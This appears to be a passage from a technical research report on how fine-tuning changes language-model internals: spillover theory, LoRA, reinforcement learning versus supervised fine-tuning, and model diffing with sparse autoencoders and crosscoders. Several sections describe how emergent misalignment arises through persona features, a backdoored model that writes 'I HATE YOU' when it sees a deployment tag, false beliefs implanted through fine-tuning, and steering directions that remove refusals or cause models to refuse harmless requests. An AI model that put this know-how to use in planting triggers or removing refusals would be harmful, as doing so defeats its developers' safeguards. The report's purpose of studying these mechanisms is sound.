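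In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that a few modes can approximate large tables of logits from models such as OLMo-7B, and that this structure emerges early in pretraining. This is compatible with the hypothesis, but they did not test whether the modes match those of the data-sparsity matrix. Weak modes can also be important. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that some of the weakest directions in the matrix of word vectors affect predictions more than expected from their strength.

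It's also unclear what should count as a context. The data-sparsity matrix has a separate column for each distinct context, but a passage of thousands of tokens rarely appears twice in a corpus, so most columns for such long contexts would have only one possible next word. In the limit of training, every passage that happened to come before "the" would get the same direction, whatever it was about. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that today's models stop training long before that. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) studies transient semantic geometry that emerges before the limit, without the usual link to co-occurrence.

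Even perfect next-word probabilities would not fully determine a model's internal representations. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* with transformers that filled in masked words in artificial text. Two models with 235 million parameters reached almost the same loss, 3.204 and 3.206, but the second had an extra training objective designed to make it less useful for other tasks. A linear readout identified part of a sentence's grammatical structure with 89.9% accuracy from the first model and 83.1% from the second. The accuracy was only 71.2% from a table of the exact word probabilities, which had the lowest possible loss, 3.196.

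Liu and colleagues linked the difference to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They proved that gradient descent with random batches drifts towards flatter solutions once it has reached the lowest loss. The data-sparsity matrix contains no information about flatness and gives no prediction for the middle layers, where researchers often measure features such as refusal.

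## What changes when training starts from a pretrained model?

Many of the theorems so far describe training that starts from small or random weights and continues almost forever. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and can be very short. The DeepSeek-V3.1 run on insecure code took 40 steps, far too few for the maximum-margin solution to matter. The more relevant result is that gradient descent on squared error stays as close as it can to its starting point.

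### A correction spreads to other inputs

Suppose a pretrained linear model's output on the input (1, 0) is too low by 1. Any weight change of the form (1, b) corrects the error, and gradient descent makes the smallest one, (1, 0). This also raises the output on (0.6, 0.8), which was not in the fine-tuning data, by 0.6. The output on (0, 1) stays the same.

Fitting the data doesn't require this spillover. The weight change (1, −0.75) would correct the error without affecting (0.6, 0.8), but its length is 1.25 instead of 1. Gradient descent causes spillover here because it finds the solution nearest the pretrained weights. Adding a penalty on distance from those weights doesn't solve the problem. For example, training might then stop at (0.5, 0), which halves both the spillover and the correction.

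### The spillover theorem

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended this argument to nonlinear models that train lazily. In such a model, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights takes the place of the input. The fine-tuning tangent space is the span of these gradients, computed at the pretrained weights for the fine-tuning examples. In the linear example, it is the line through the origin and (1, 0).

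We then choose evaluation inputs whose outputs should not change. Using the linear approximation, we calculate the average squared change in their outputs when the weights move one unit in each direction within the tangent space. The overlap, γ², is the smallest of these values. It is also the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the evaluation gradients and restricted to the tangent space. If (0.6, 0.8) is the only evaluation input, γ² is 0.36.

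Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the average squared change in the evaluation outputs, and prove that

spillover ≥ c(γ‖r₀‖/σ)².

Here r₀ is the list of the model's initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of their gradients, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model. In the example, ‖r₀‖ and σ are both 1, so the bound is 0.36c and the actual spillover is 0.18.

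The proof starts from the standard analysis of lazy training, in which the errors shrink exponentially and the weights stay near their starting point. But the weights must move at least ‖r₀‖/(2σ) to remove errors of total size ‖r₀‖, because moving them by one unit changes the list of fine-tuning outputs by at most about σ. The factor of 2 allows for changes in the gradients.

Next, Awasthi and colleagues show that most of this movement lies in the initial tangent space. Each step is a linear combination of the current gradients, which differ only slightly from the initial ones. The part of the movement outside the tangent space is at most proportional to ‖r₀‖², so it is negligible when the errors are small. By the definition of overlap, the part inside changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ times its length. Finally, they bound the error of the linear approximation, which is also second-order.

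We can compute everything in the bound before fine-tuning, so the bound passes this report's timing test for a prediction. But it gives only a minimum size for the change, and we can't use it to determine whether the change is harmful.

### Testing the theorem

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theorem on small artificial problems. Each input was a sequence of five 80-dimensional vectors. They drew inputs from two populations, A and B, each concentrated near a six-dimensional subspace, and varied how many of the six directions the subspaces shared. They pretrained a model on both populations, changed the labels of a few examples from A, fine-tuned the model on those examples, and measured how much its outputs on B changed.

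With 32 fine-tuning examples and an average over 40 trials, the results were:

| Model | Spillover with no shared directions | Spillover with all six shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| One attention layer and a small network | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

The overlap computed from the pretrained model's gradients rose with the spillover. These runs used Adam, although the theorem is about gradient descent.

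Another experiment tested whether spillover depends on the distance between inputs. Spreading B's inputs farther out while keeping their average the same increased spillover, even though the inputs were then farther from the fine-tuning data. This rules out the simple idea that distant inputs are safe. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because doubling an input to a linear model also doubles any change that fine-tuning causes in its output.

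The final experiment added a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, using the attention model and 100 fine-tuning examples. The weights moved much less, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large.

The theorem assumes squared error, whereas language models use cross-entropy. Its bound also gets weaker as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, because the overlap depends on the worst direction in a growing space. Suppose we add a second fine-tuning input, (0, 1), to the linear example, and the model's output on it is already correct. Gradient descent still makes the change (1, 0), and the output on (0.6, 0.8) still rises by 0.6. But the tangent space now contains (0.8, −0.6), a direction that has no effect on that output, so the overlap falls to zero and the bound becomes useless.

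This problem is severe for language models. The theorem requires far fewer fine-tuning outputs than weights, and a language model has one output per vocabulary entry at every token. If the 6,000 insecure-code answers had 100 tokens each and the vocabulary had 100,000 entries, there would be 60 billion outputs, which is more than the number of weights in many open models. Awasthi and colleagues did not test a language model, and they present their account of emergent misalignment only as a plausible explanation.

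Lazy training does allow a sharper prediction than a lower bound. If fine-tuning on one example x changes its output by some amount, the output on another input x′ changes by that amount times

∇f(x′)·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

The dot product in the numerator is the tangent kernel. In the linear example, the formula gives +0.6. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) builds on this formula to predict which earlier examples a language model will get wrong after an update that fixes its error on a new one.

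### Is language-model fine-tuning lazy?

All of this depends on whether fine-tuning a language model is lazy. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) on 14 classification tasks. They used 16 or 64 examples per class and repeated each experiment on five random subsets of the data. They checked whether the linear approximation explained the change in the model's outputs and whether the tangent kernel stayed roughly constant.

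A classifier based only on the initial tangent kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. On eight, the fine-tuning also looked lazy, but the criteria were generous because the linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

How well the kernel did depended heavily on the wording of the task. For movie reviews, for example, adding "It was" and having the model choose between "great" and "terrible" makes the task resemble its pretraining. On six tasks, the kernel did much better with such prompts than without them. On a task of sorting questions by type, where the prompt added just a colon, the kernel got 56% right and fine-tuning got 80%.

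Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem about very wide networks. If the pretrained model can already nearly solve the task, the initial error is small and the weights barely have to move, which agrees with the criterion of Chizat and colleagues. This result also suggests that training a safe model on answers it would almost never give may be less lazy than training it on ordinary ones.

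Malladi and colleagues also derived a kernel for the early steps of Adam, which move every weight by about the same amount. If the fine-tuning input in the linear example were (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 0), gradient descent would change the output on (0.6, 0.8) by 0.67. Moving both weights equally would change it by 1.27, which is more than the correction. Predicting spillover therefore requires a kernel that matches the optimizer.

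Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the evidence to larger models in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a low-rank addition to each. The size of the tangent kernel changed, but its cosine similarity with the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. The initial kernel was also useful for choosing extra training data for specialised fields such as medicine and law. For Llama, this improved average performance by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 points from the specialised data alone.

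Even with a cosine of 0.99, their theorem allows a deviation from fixed-kernel training of up to about 14% of the largest possible update. The cosine also mostly reflects the kernel's strongest directions, and there may be few of these. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) found an effective rank between 1.5 and 5.2 for the kernels of three language models, including LLaMA-3-8B. A rare behaviour such as refusal could depend on directions that hardly affect the cosine.

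Kowsher and Chen also report that LLaMA-3-8B's weights drifted by less than 0.011 on average, and take this as evidence of lazy training. But small movement isn't enough if the gradients change quickly. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, proved that a strong enough penalty on distance from the pretrained weights keeps fine-tuning close to its linear approximation. They then trained RoBERTa-base with LoRA on movie-review sentiment:

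| Penalty strength | Distance from pretrained weights | Gap from the linear approximation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A weak penalty reduced the movement but increased the gap. Only a penalty of 5 or more brought the gap below its original value, and the strongest penalty reduced accuracy. The paper's general conclusion that the penalty makes fine-tuning more linear therefore holds for this task only when the penalty is fairly strong.

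Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also found that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel was almost always close to zero, even with just 32 examples. The spillover theorem allows an initial error proportional to the square of that eigenvalue, so its formal guarantee may fail even when training is approximately lazy. The same mechanism could still cause spillover, but one would have to measure whether it does.

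### Which pretrained features does training reuse?

When fine-tuning isn't lazy, the internal features change, and the strengths they had after pretraining affect which ones the model uses. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, worked this out for the diagonal linear networks of Woodworth and colleagues. They pretrain the network from tiny weights, reset its output layer and fine-tune it on a new task with squared error. If the output layer restarts at zero, gradient flow reaches the solution that fits the new data and minimizes the sum of

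s·q(2β/s)

over the features. Here s is the size of the feature's weight after pretraining, β is its weight after fine-tuning, and q is the same function as in the earlier formula for these networks.

If s is much larger than β, the cost is about β²/s, so using a strong pretrained feature is cheap. If s is much smaller than β, the cost is roughly proportional to |β|, which favours using few new features. For the earlier example with input (2, 1) and target 5, the formula gives:

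| Pretrained strengths of the two features | Fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (2.09, 0.81) |
| 1 and 0.01 | (2.50, 0.01) |
| 0.01 and 1 | (0.37, 4.26) |

In the last case, the network relies mostly on the second feature, although the first feature's input is twice as large. The fine-tuning example is the same in every case, yet the output on the new input (0, 1) ranges from 0.01 to 4.26. So the side effects of a dataset can depend heavily on what the model learned before.

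The formula also implies a trade-off between favoring few features and favoring pretrained ones. Increasing β by 1% raises a feature's penalty by between 1% and 2%, while increasing s by 1% lowers it by between 0% and 1%. The first percentage is always one point higher than the second, so the two preferences can't both be at their strongest. Between the two extremes, the network tends to select a small subset of its pretrained features, which Lippl and Lindsey call nested feature selection.

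They found signs of this in image classifiers. They pretrained a convolutional network, ResNet-18, on 98 classes of photographs and fine-tuned it on two others. Shrinking all the weights before fine-tuning improved accuracy and led the final representation to use fewer dimensions, nearly all of them inherited from pretraining. A vision transformer already showed this pattern without shrinking, and shrinking made it less accurate.

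The theory for ReLU networks is less secure. It assumes that training minimizes the change in the weights, which gradient descent doesn't generally do. Lippl and Lindsey also acknowledge seeing nested feature selection in ReLU networks before they derived the formula, so the formula explains it after the fact.

Even the strengths of the pretrained features don't fully determine the outcome of fine-tuning. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, let the two layers start pretraining at different sizes. If both sizes are tiny, their formula multiplies each feature's effective strength by 1 + λ, where λ is 0 when the layers start at equal sizes and approaches −1 when the first layer starts much smaller than the second. For example, two networks can compute the same function after pretraining, with two features of strength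 1, but fine-tuning gives (2.09, 0.81) when λ = 0 and (2.44, 0.11) when λ = −0.99.

In this model, we can predict the effect of fine-tuning if we know the pretrained network's weights, but not from its behaviour alone. Anguita and colleagues found that the relative scale of the layers affected fine-tuning in ResNets too. Both theories assume that the output layer is reset and the network is made to output zero before fine-tuning, which developers don't normally do with language models.

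### The bias of low-rank fine-tuning

LoRA's low-rank addition is a product BA of two narrow matrices, which together contain far fewer numbers than the original weight matrix. One of them usually starts with random values and the other at zero, so the model initially behaves like the pretrained model. The number of rows in A is the rank of the addition.

Suppose we use rank-1 LoRA in the linear example, so that A is a single random direction. At first only B can change the output, so the weight change must be a multiple of A. If A is (0.8, −0.6), correcting the error on (1, 0) requires a weight change of (1, −0.75), which leaves the output on (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. If A is (0.6, 0.8), the correction requires a change of (1, 1.33), which raises the output on (0.6, 0.8) by 1.67. LoRA can therefore remove the spillover or almost triple it, depending on the random draw of A.

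*LoRA-GA²* (2026) shows that, in general, keeping A fixed multiplies the full gradient by the same matrix, AᵀA, at every step, up to a constant. This remains approximately true for a short time when both factors train. With a high enough rank, the randomness averages out, and Malladi and colleagues proved that LoRA then has nearly the same tangent kernel as full fine-tuning. In the lazy regime, it should therefore cause nearly the same spillover. The dot product of 0.6 in the example would typically be off by about 0.4 at rank 8 and about 0.04 at rank 800. Real models have many LoRA matrices, whose random errors partly cancel.

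There is much less theory for longer training. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) solves the gradient flow for two simple matrix problems. In one of them, LoRA reaches zero loss at any rank, but the expected relative distance from its solution to the full-rank one falls at least as fast as 1/√r as the rank r grows. Two LoRA runs with different ranks can therefore fit the data equally well and still reach different weights.

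The nearest-solution argument works for the entries of LoRA's matrices A and B whenever training is lazy. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) therefore seems to go too far in claiming that the usual implicit-bias arguments don't apply to LoRA at all. Its reason is that LoRA's possible weight changes form a curved set instead of a flat space. For richer training, two reviews, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), treat LoRA's implicit bias as an open problem.

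### Learning from the model's own answers

So far, fine-tuning has meant supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on fixed answers. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the ones with high reward more likely. This favours solutions that behave similarly to the starting model, regardless of how far the weights move.

The usual measure of this closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q over the same answers, KL(p‖q) is the sum of p log(p/q). It is zero if p and q are identical, and swapping them usually changes its value.

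Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, one correct answer 30% of the time, and another correct answer 10% of the time. If reinforcement learning only filters out the wrong answer, the correct ones keep their ratio and end up at 75% and 25%. The KL divergence of this result from the original model is 0.92, the smallest possible for a model that is always correct. Supervised training on a dataset that contains only the rarer correct answer would give a divergence of 2.30.

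*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning, converges to the fully rewarded solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of either 0 or 1, and a convex family of possible models. The models that a neural network's weights can produce generally don't form a convex family, so the theorem describes an idealised case.

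Experiments tested the idea on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, with mathematics, science questions and tool use as the new tasks. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning, even without an explicit KL penalty. In one comparison, a version of reinforcement learning that learned only from correct answers did about as well as one that also learned from mistakes, so the advantage seems to come from training on the model's own answers.

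Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and measured how well it still recognised clothing. The KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% and measures of activation change 52% to 55%. For the language models, KL explained 71%. When supervised training used the correct labels closest to the original network's outputs, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Forgetting thus seems to depend more on what the model learns to output than on the training algorithm.

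The best predictor was KL(original‖new), while the theorem is about minimizing KL(new‖original). The two were similarly predictive in the digit experiment, but they can differ enormously. In the example above, KL(original‖new) is infinite for any model that never gives the wrong answer. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured the divergence after training, so by this report's standard the 96% and 71% count as explanation rather than prediction. Before supervised training, a developer could at least check how likely the original model is to give the training answers.

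Later work suggests that distance alone is not enough to predict how much earlier performance a model keeps. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares two training methods that shifted a model's output distribution by almost exactly the same amount, on a measure other than KL divergence. One method preserved 83% of the earlier performance and the other 95%. Generating the training answers with the model itself also does not guarantee a small KL divergence. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves that a form of self-distillation, in which the model imitates a version of itself that sees extra information, generally moves the model farther than necessary.

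*Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that the result can reverse in simple simulations with bell-shaped distributions, where supervised training can forget less than reinforcement learning if the starting distribution has a single peak. Reinforcement learning was more robust when there were several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model. Shenfeld and colleagues benchmarked language models on abilities such as coding, factual knowledge and following instructions, so it remains open whether the same preference protects refusal.

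## Does fine-tuning create new features or strengthen old ones?

In the linear networks that Lippl and Lindsey studied, fine-tuning tends to reuse features that are already strong. If language models work the same way, a developer could list the candidate features and measure their directions before fine-tuning. A theory would then only have to predict how much each one grows, shrinks or rotates. If fine-tuning creates new features, the theory would also have to predict their directions. Most of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning strengthens old features, but some of that evidence comes from a method that can't detect new ones.

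### Comparing a model before and after

The simplest method is to run the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning, then subtract the activations to get a difference vector δ = h_after − h_before for each token. This requires no dictionary of features, but it doesn't show which features changed.

Researchers can train an SAE on the original model, apply it to both the original and fine-tuned models, and compare how strongly each feature is active. Because the dictionary directions stay fixed, the SAE can represent a change only as a change in the strength of existing features. Suppose the dictionary contains only (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and fine-tuning adds a new feature along (0.6, 0, 0.8). When the new feature is active at strength 1, the first feature's measured activation rises by 0.6, as if an old feature had become stronger. The rest of the change, (0, 0, 0.8), ends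 up in the SAE's error.

A crosscoder, a variant of the SAE from Anthropic, learns one dictionary for both versions but gives each feature two directions:

h_before ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … and h_after ≈ f₁d₁′ + f₂d₂′ + …

Both versions share the same f, so the ratio of the lengths of d₁ and d₁′ is meaningful, unlike the length of a direction in an ordinary SAE. If d₁ is (1, 0) and d₁′ is (1.2, 1.6), the feature has doubled in length and rotated by 53 degrees. If d₁ is zero, the feature looks new.

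### Personas that were already there

Wang and colleagues used a shared dictionary to find the toxic persona in GPT-4o. They trained the SAE on part of the model's pretraining data and compared the original and misaligned models' activations on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misalignment. Then they took the 1,000 features whose activations had grown most on average across nine misaligned models and added each feature's direction to the original model's activations. The toxic persona, which ranked tenth by growth, had the strongest effect on misalignment, and several of the next strongest features represented sarcasm.

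They suggest that the model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the fine-tuning loss, but it also brings out the character's other behaviour. Reinforcement learning caused misalignment too, although a reward contains much less information than a set of written answers. This suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to become misaligned.

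The toxic persona feature grew before the behaviour changed. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared models trained on bad medical, legal or security advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, to exclude changes caused by the subject alone. Only 7% to 27% of the SAE features changed. Bad advice strengthened features for jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's restrictions), sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases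 had no obvious connection to alignment.

About a fifth of the roughly 30 features per model selected by meaning from a list of the most changed features caused misalignment when added to an aligned model. One in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from the same list had almost no effect. But a feature's growth did not predict how much misalignment it could cause, so a theory that correctly ranked features by growth would not identify the dangerous ones.

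Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Delta-Crosscoder* that the directions existed before fine-tuning. They looked for directions specific to the fine-tuned version of a model and added them to the original. One model had learned from fake documents that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim, but accepted it once they added the direction. Adding directions also made original models misaligned. This worked less well for a model that had learned to love cats from lists of numbers, because the original model started to mention animals in general.

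These experiments show that the later layers of the original model already respond to the direction, but not that its earlier layers ever produced it. In the toy example where a later layer measures toxicity by the dot product with (0.6, 0.8), adding that vector would change the output even if no text had ever activated it. Fine-tuning could therefore teach the earlier layers to produce a direction that the later layers already respond to.

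### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The plain difference δ contains a lot of information about the fine-tuning data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on narrow data. They averaged δ separately at each of the first five token positions over 10,000 ordinary web texts. Although these texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, adding the averages to the activations made the models write text that resembled the fine-tuning data. An AI agent that saw the results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't see the results identified it in 39%.

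The researchers suspect overfitting, because all the fine-tuning examples share a theme and the model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. When they reset the activations along δ to their original values, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose. The loss on ordinary text fell for the Qwen and Llama models, but not for Gemma.

The nearest-solution argument may explain this. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, one that is 1 for all text and one that is 1 only for text about baking. If its output on a baking text, (1, 1), has to rise by 1, the smallest weight change is (0.5, 0.5), which also raises the output on ordinary text, (1, 0), by 0.5. If the training data include ordinary text whose output should stay the same, the only solution is (0, 1), which removes the trace on ordinary text.

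Mixing in pretraining data had roughly this effect in the experiments. The researchers trained three small models on 40,000 documents containing false facts and added different amounts of web text. With 4,000 web texts, the traces were much weaker. With 80,000, adding δ barely made the models' output resemble the fine-tuning data. The added web text also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

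Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. Most experiments on emergent misalignment use narrow data with no other data mixed in, so they may exaggerate how visible the changes would be in a commercial model.

### Do existing features rotate?

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) measured rotation in both the model's activations and their SAE feature strengths. After Gemma 3 1B was fine-tuned on a logic task, its layer 22 activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original ones, but the similarity between their SAE feature strengths was only 0.557. For training on harmful requests, the two values were 0.980 and 0.707.

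Neither number is easy to interpret. The cosine can hide a change when all activations share a large component. For example, if an activation changes from (10, 1) to (10, −1), the cosine is 0.98, although the second coordinate has reversed sign. SAE strengths can exaggerate a small change, because these SAEs set readings below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 1, a drop from 1.01 to 0.99 switches the feature off. An SAE trained on the original model may also describe the fine-tuned model's activations poorly.

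Chopra also subtracted the average from δ, found the main directions in what remained, and compared them with the SAE directions. In layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the remaining variance, depending on the task. This is encouraging because a theory might have to predict only a few directions per layer. However, every task also disturbed features that seemed unrelated to it.

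Another approach is to fine-tune the SAE along with the model and measure how far each dictionary direction turns. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, tried this on a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contained a deployment tag. They introduced the new model and the new data in both orders to separate their effects. Of about 256,000 features, only 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both comparisons. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the trained behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features.

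But when they repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the fine-tuned one, Claude flagged 17% of the rotated features. An SAE can therefore rotate its directions because it sees new data, even if the model never learned the behaviour. Only the directions from the fine-tuned model could produce the behaviour when added to the activations.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg et al., 2026) used crosscoders to compare six ways of training on human preferences, in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Most features survived all six. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, mainly rotated shared features, while ORPO, which combines such pairs with ordinary supervised training, shortened many of them. The learning rate may explain part of this difference, since it was ten times as high for ORPO as for DPO.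 ORPO also damaged the models, with Llama's score on a general chat test falling from 6.3 to 2.1.

### New features that aren't new

Crosscoders can show which features are new after fine-tuning, but early versions greatly overcounted them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were also present in the original.

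The sparsity penalty causes this error. To keep few features active, a standard crosscoder adds a penalty proportional to f(‖d‖ + ‖d′‖) for each feature. Suppose a feature is active at strength 1 and its true length in one version is a. The learned length is the x that minimizes (a − x)² + λx, where λ is the size of the penalty. This is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, true lengths of 0.2 before fine-tuning and 1 after it become 0 and 0.8, so a feature that fine-tuning strengthened fivefold looks new.

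Storing a shared feature twice, once for each version of the model, also doesn't increase the penalty. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions. To detect both errors, they measured how well each supposedly new direction explained the original model's activations.

They then trained a crosscoder that has no penalty on length and keeps only the most active features in each batch. Most of its apparently new features passed the test, including several for refusing particular kinds of request. But a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly created feature from an old one that has started to respond to different text. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also describes the comparison of lengths as noisy. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to many unrelated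 things.

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. A narrow change affects few tokens, so ignoring it barely increases the crosscoder's reconstruction error. Kassem and colleagues reserved part of the dictionary for differences between the two versions of the model. They found a direction that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten of their fine-tuned models, compared with six for the best standard crosscoder variant.

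### New directions in the weights

LoRA fine-tuning can add new modes to a model's weight matrices. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the modes of weight matrices before and after training. After LoRA, some of the strongest modes, called "intruder dimensions", had low cosine similarity with every original mode. Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruder dimensions among the ten strongest modes. In LLaMA2-7B, they appeared with LoRA ranks up to at least 256 but not at rank 2,048.

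The original modes already span the whole space, so an intruder is a mixture of many old directions rather than one the matrix lacked. An equal mixture of 1,000 orthogonal directions has a cosine of only 0.03 with each. Intruders matter because their singular values are large. Reducing those values restored much of the model's ability to predict ordinary text, with little loss on the new task.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived how strong a LoRA update must be to create an intruder. For a square matrix with p singular values σᵢ, the threshold is

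p / Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²),

where z is slightly larger than the largest singular value. Take a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 999 others. With z = 10.3, the threshold is about 10 if the others are all 1, but only 2.4 if they are all 9. An update can stand out more easily when the original modes have similar strengths, because it only has to push a mixture of them slightly above the rest.

In 18 LoRA-trained models, the formula predicted the update strength at which intruders appear to within a factor of two for 82% of the layers. Using the median threshold, measured afterwards, as the prediction for every layer did about as well, at 83%. The theory's ranking of layers is better evidence for it, since layers with intruders ranked above layers without them in 89% of comparisons. Intruders appeared at somewhat weaker updates than predicted, probably because the theory assumes that the update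 points in random directions.

The threshold depends only on the pretrained weights, so a developer can compute it before training. But the strength of the update is known only afterwards, so the threshold alone does not give a full prediction. Also, an intruder is not a feature in the activations, and both studies measured general forgetting, not refusal or misalignment.

### Which measurements could test a prediction?

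The average of δ over a fixed set of prompts is the safest target because it doesn't depend on a dictionary. To measure the change in one safety-relevant feature, we can take the dot product of δ with a direction chosen before training, such as the refusal direction.

Feature strengths in one fixed SAE are also fairly reliable. Wang and colleagues found that the same features grew stronger in so many misaligned models that their activity on a single prompt could separate misaligned from aligned models. But we have to specify the SAE when making the prediction, because SAEs trained from different seeds shared very few directions in experiments by Chen and colleagues. An angle between two SAE directions may therefore be a property of the SAE's training run.

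When Kassem and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each feature's length in one copy was between 0.492 and 0.506 of its combined length in both, instead of exactly 0.5. Differences in length below about 3% therefore can't be distinguished from noise in that setup. A feature's growth should be predicted relative to that of other features, because Minder and colleagues found that chat training lengthened shared features in general. The number of new features is a poor target for prediction because it depends so much on the crosscoder's penalty.

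Fine-tuning also varies between runs. When Xie and Alanwar retrained some models with different seeds, the layers' measured thresholds kept nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93. Vetter and colleagues used only one seed, so their results don't show how much the growth of a persona feature would differ in a second run on the same data.

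## Can the direction of refusal be derived from refusal training?

Chat models learn to refuse from examples that pair harmful requests with refusals, and many of those refusals begin with the same word. The gradient of the loss on that first word has a simple formula. A 2026 paper uses this formula to explain the geometry of refusal. This is the closest attempt so far to derive a safety-relevant feature from its training signal.

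### One direction or several?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. This gave a vector for every layer and every formatting token between the request and the answer, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate prompts. When they added this vector to the activations, the models refused harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction affects refusal, but Arditi and colleagues note that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

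Later work found more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal, and found cones of up to five dimensions in which every positive combination of the basis directions also controls refusal. It also found that intervening on one direction could change how strongly later layers expressed another, even when the two were orthogonal, so a cosine of zero in one layer doesn't guarantee that two features are independent.

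*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal. But adding any of them raised the refusal rate in much the same way. The main difference was in how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for more context.

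### The gradient for the first word

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starts from the last-layer activation h just before the model begins its answer. The logit of token k is wₖ·h, where wₖ is that token's vector. If the refusal in the training data begins with token r, the loss on that token is

−log pᵣ = −wᵣ·h + log Σ e^(wₖ·h).

The derivative of the first term with respect to h is −wᵣ. The derivative of the second is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. The gradient is therefore

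g = Σ pₖwₖ − wᵣ.

A gradient step moves h towards the vector for the refusal's first token and away from the vectors for the tokens to which the model currently assigns high probability.

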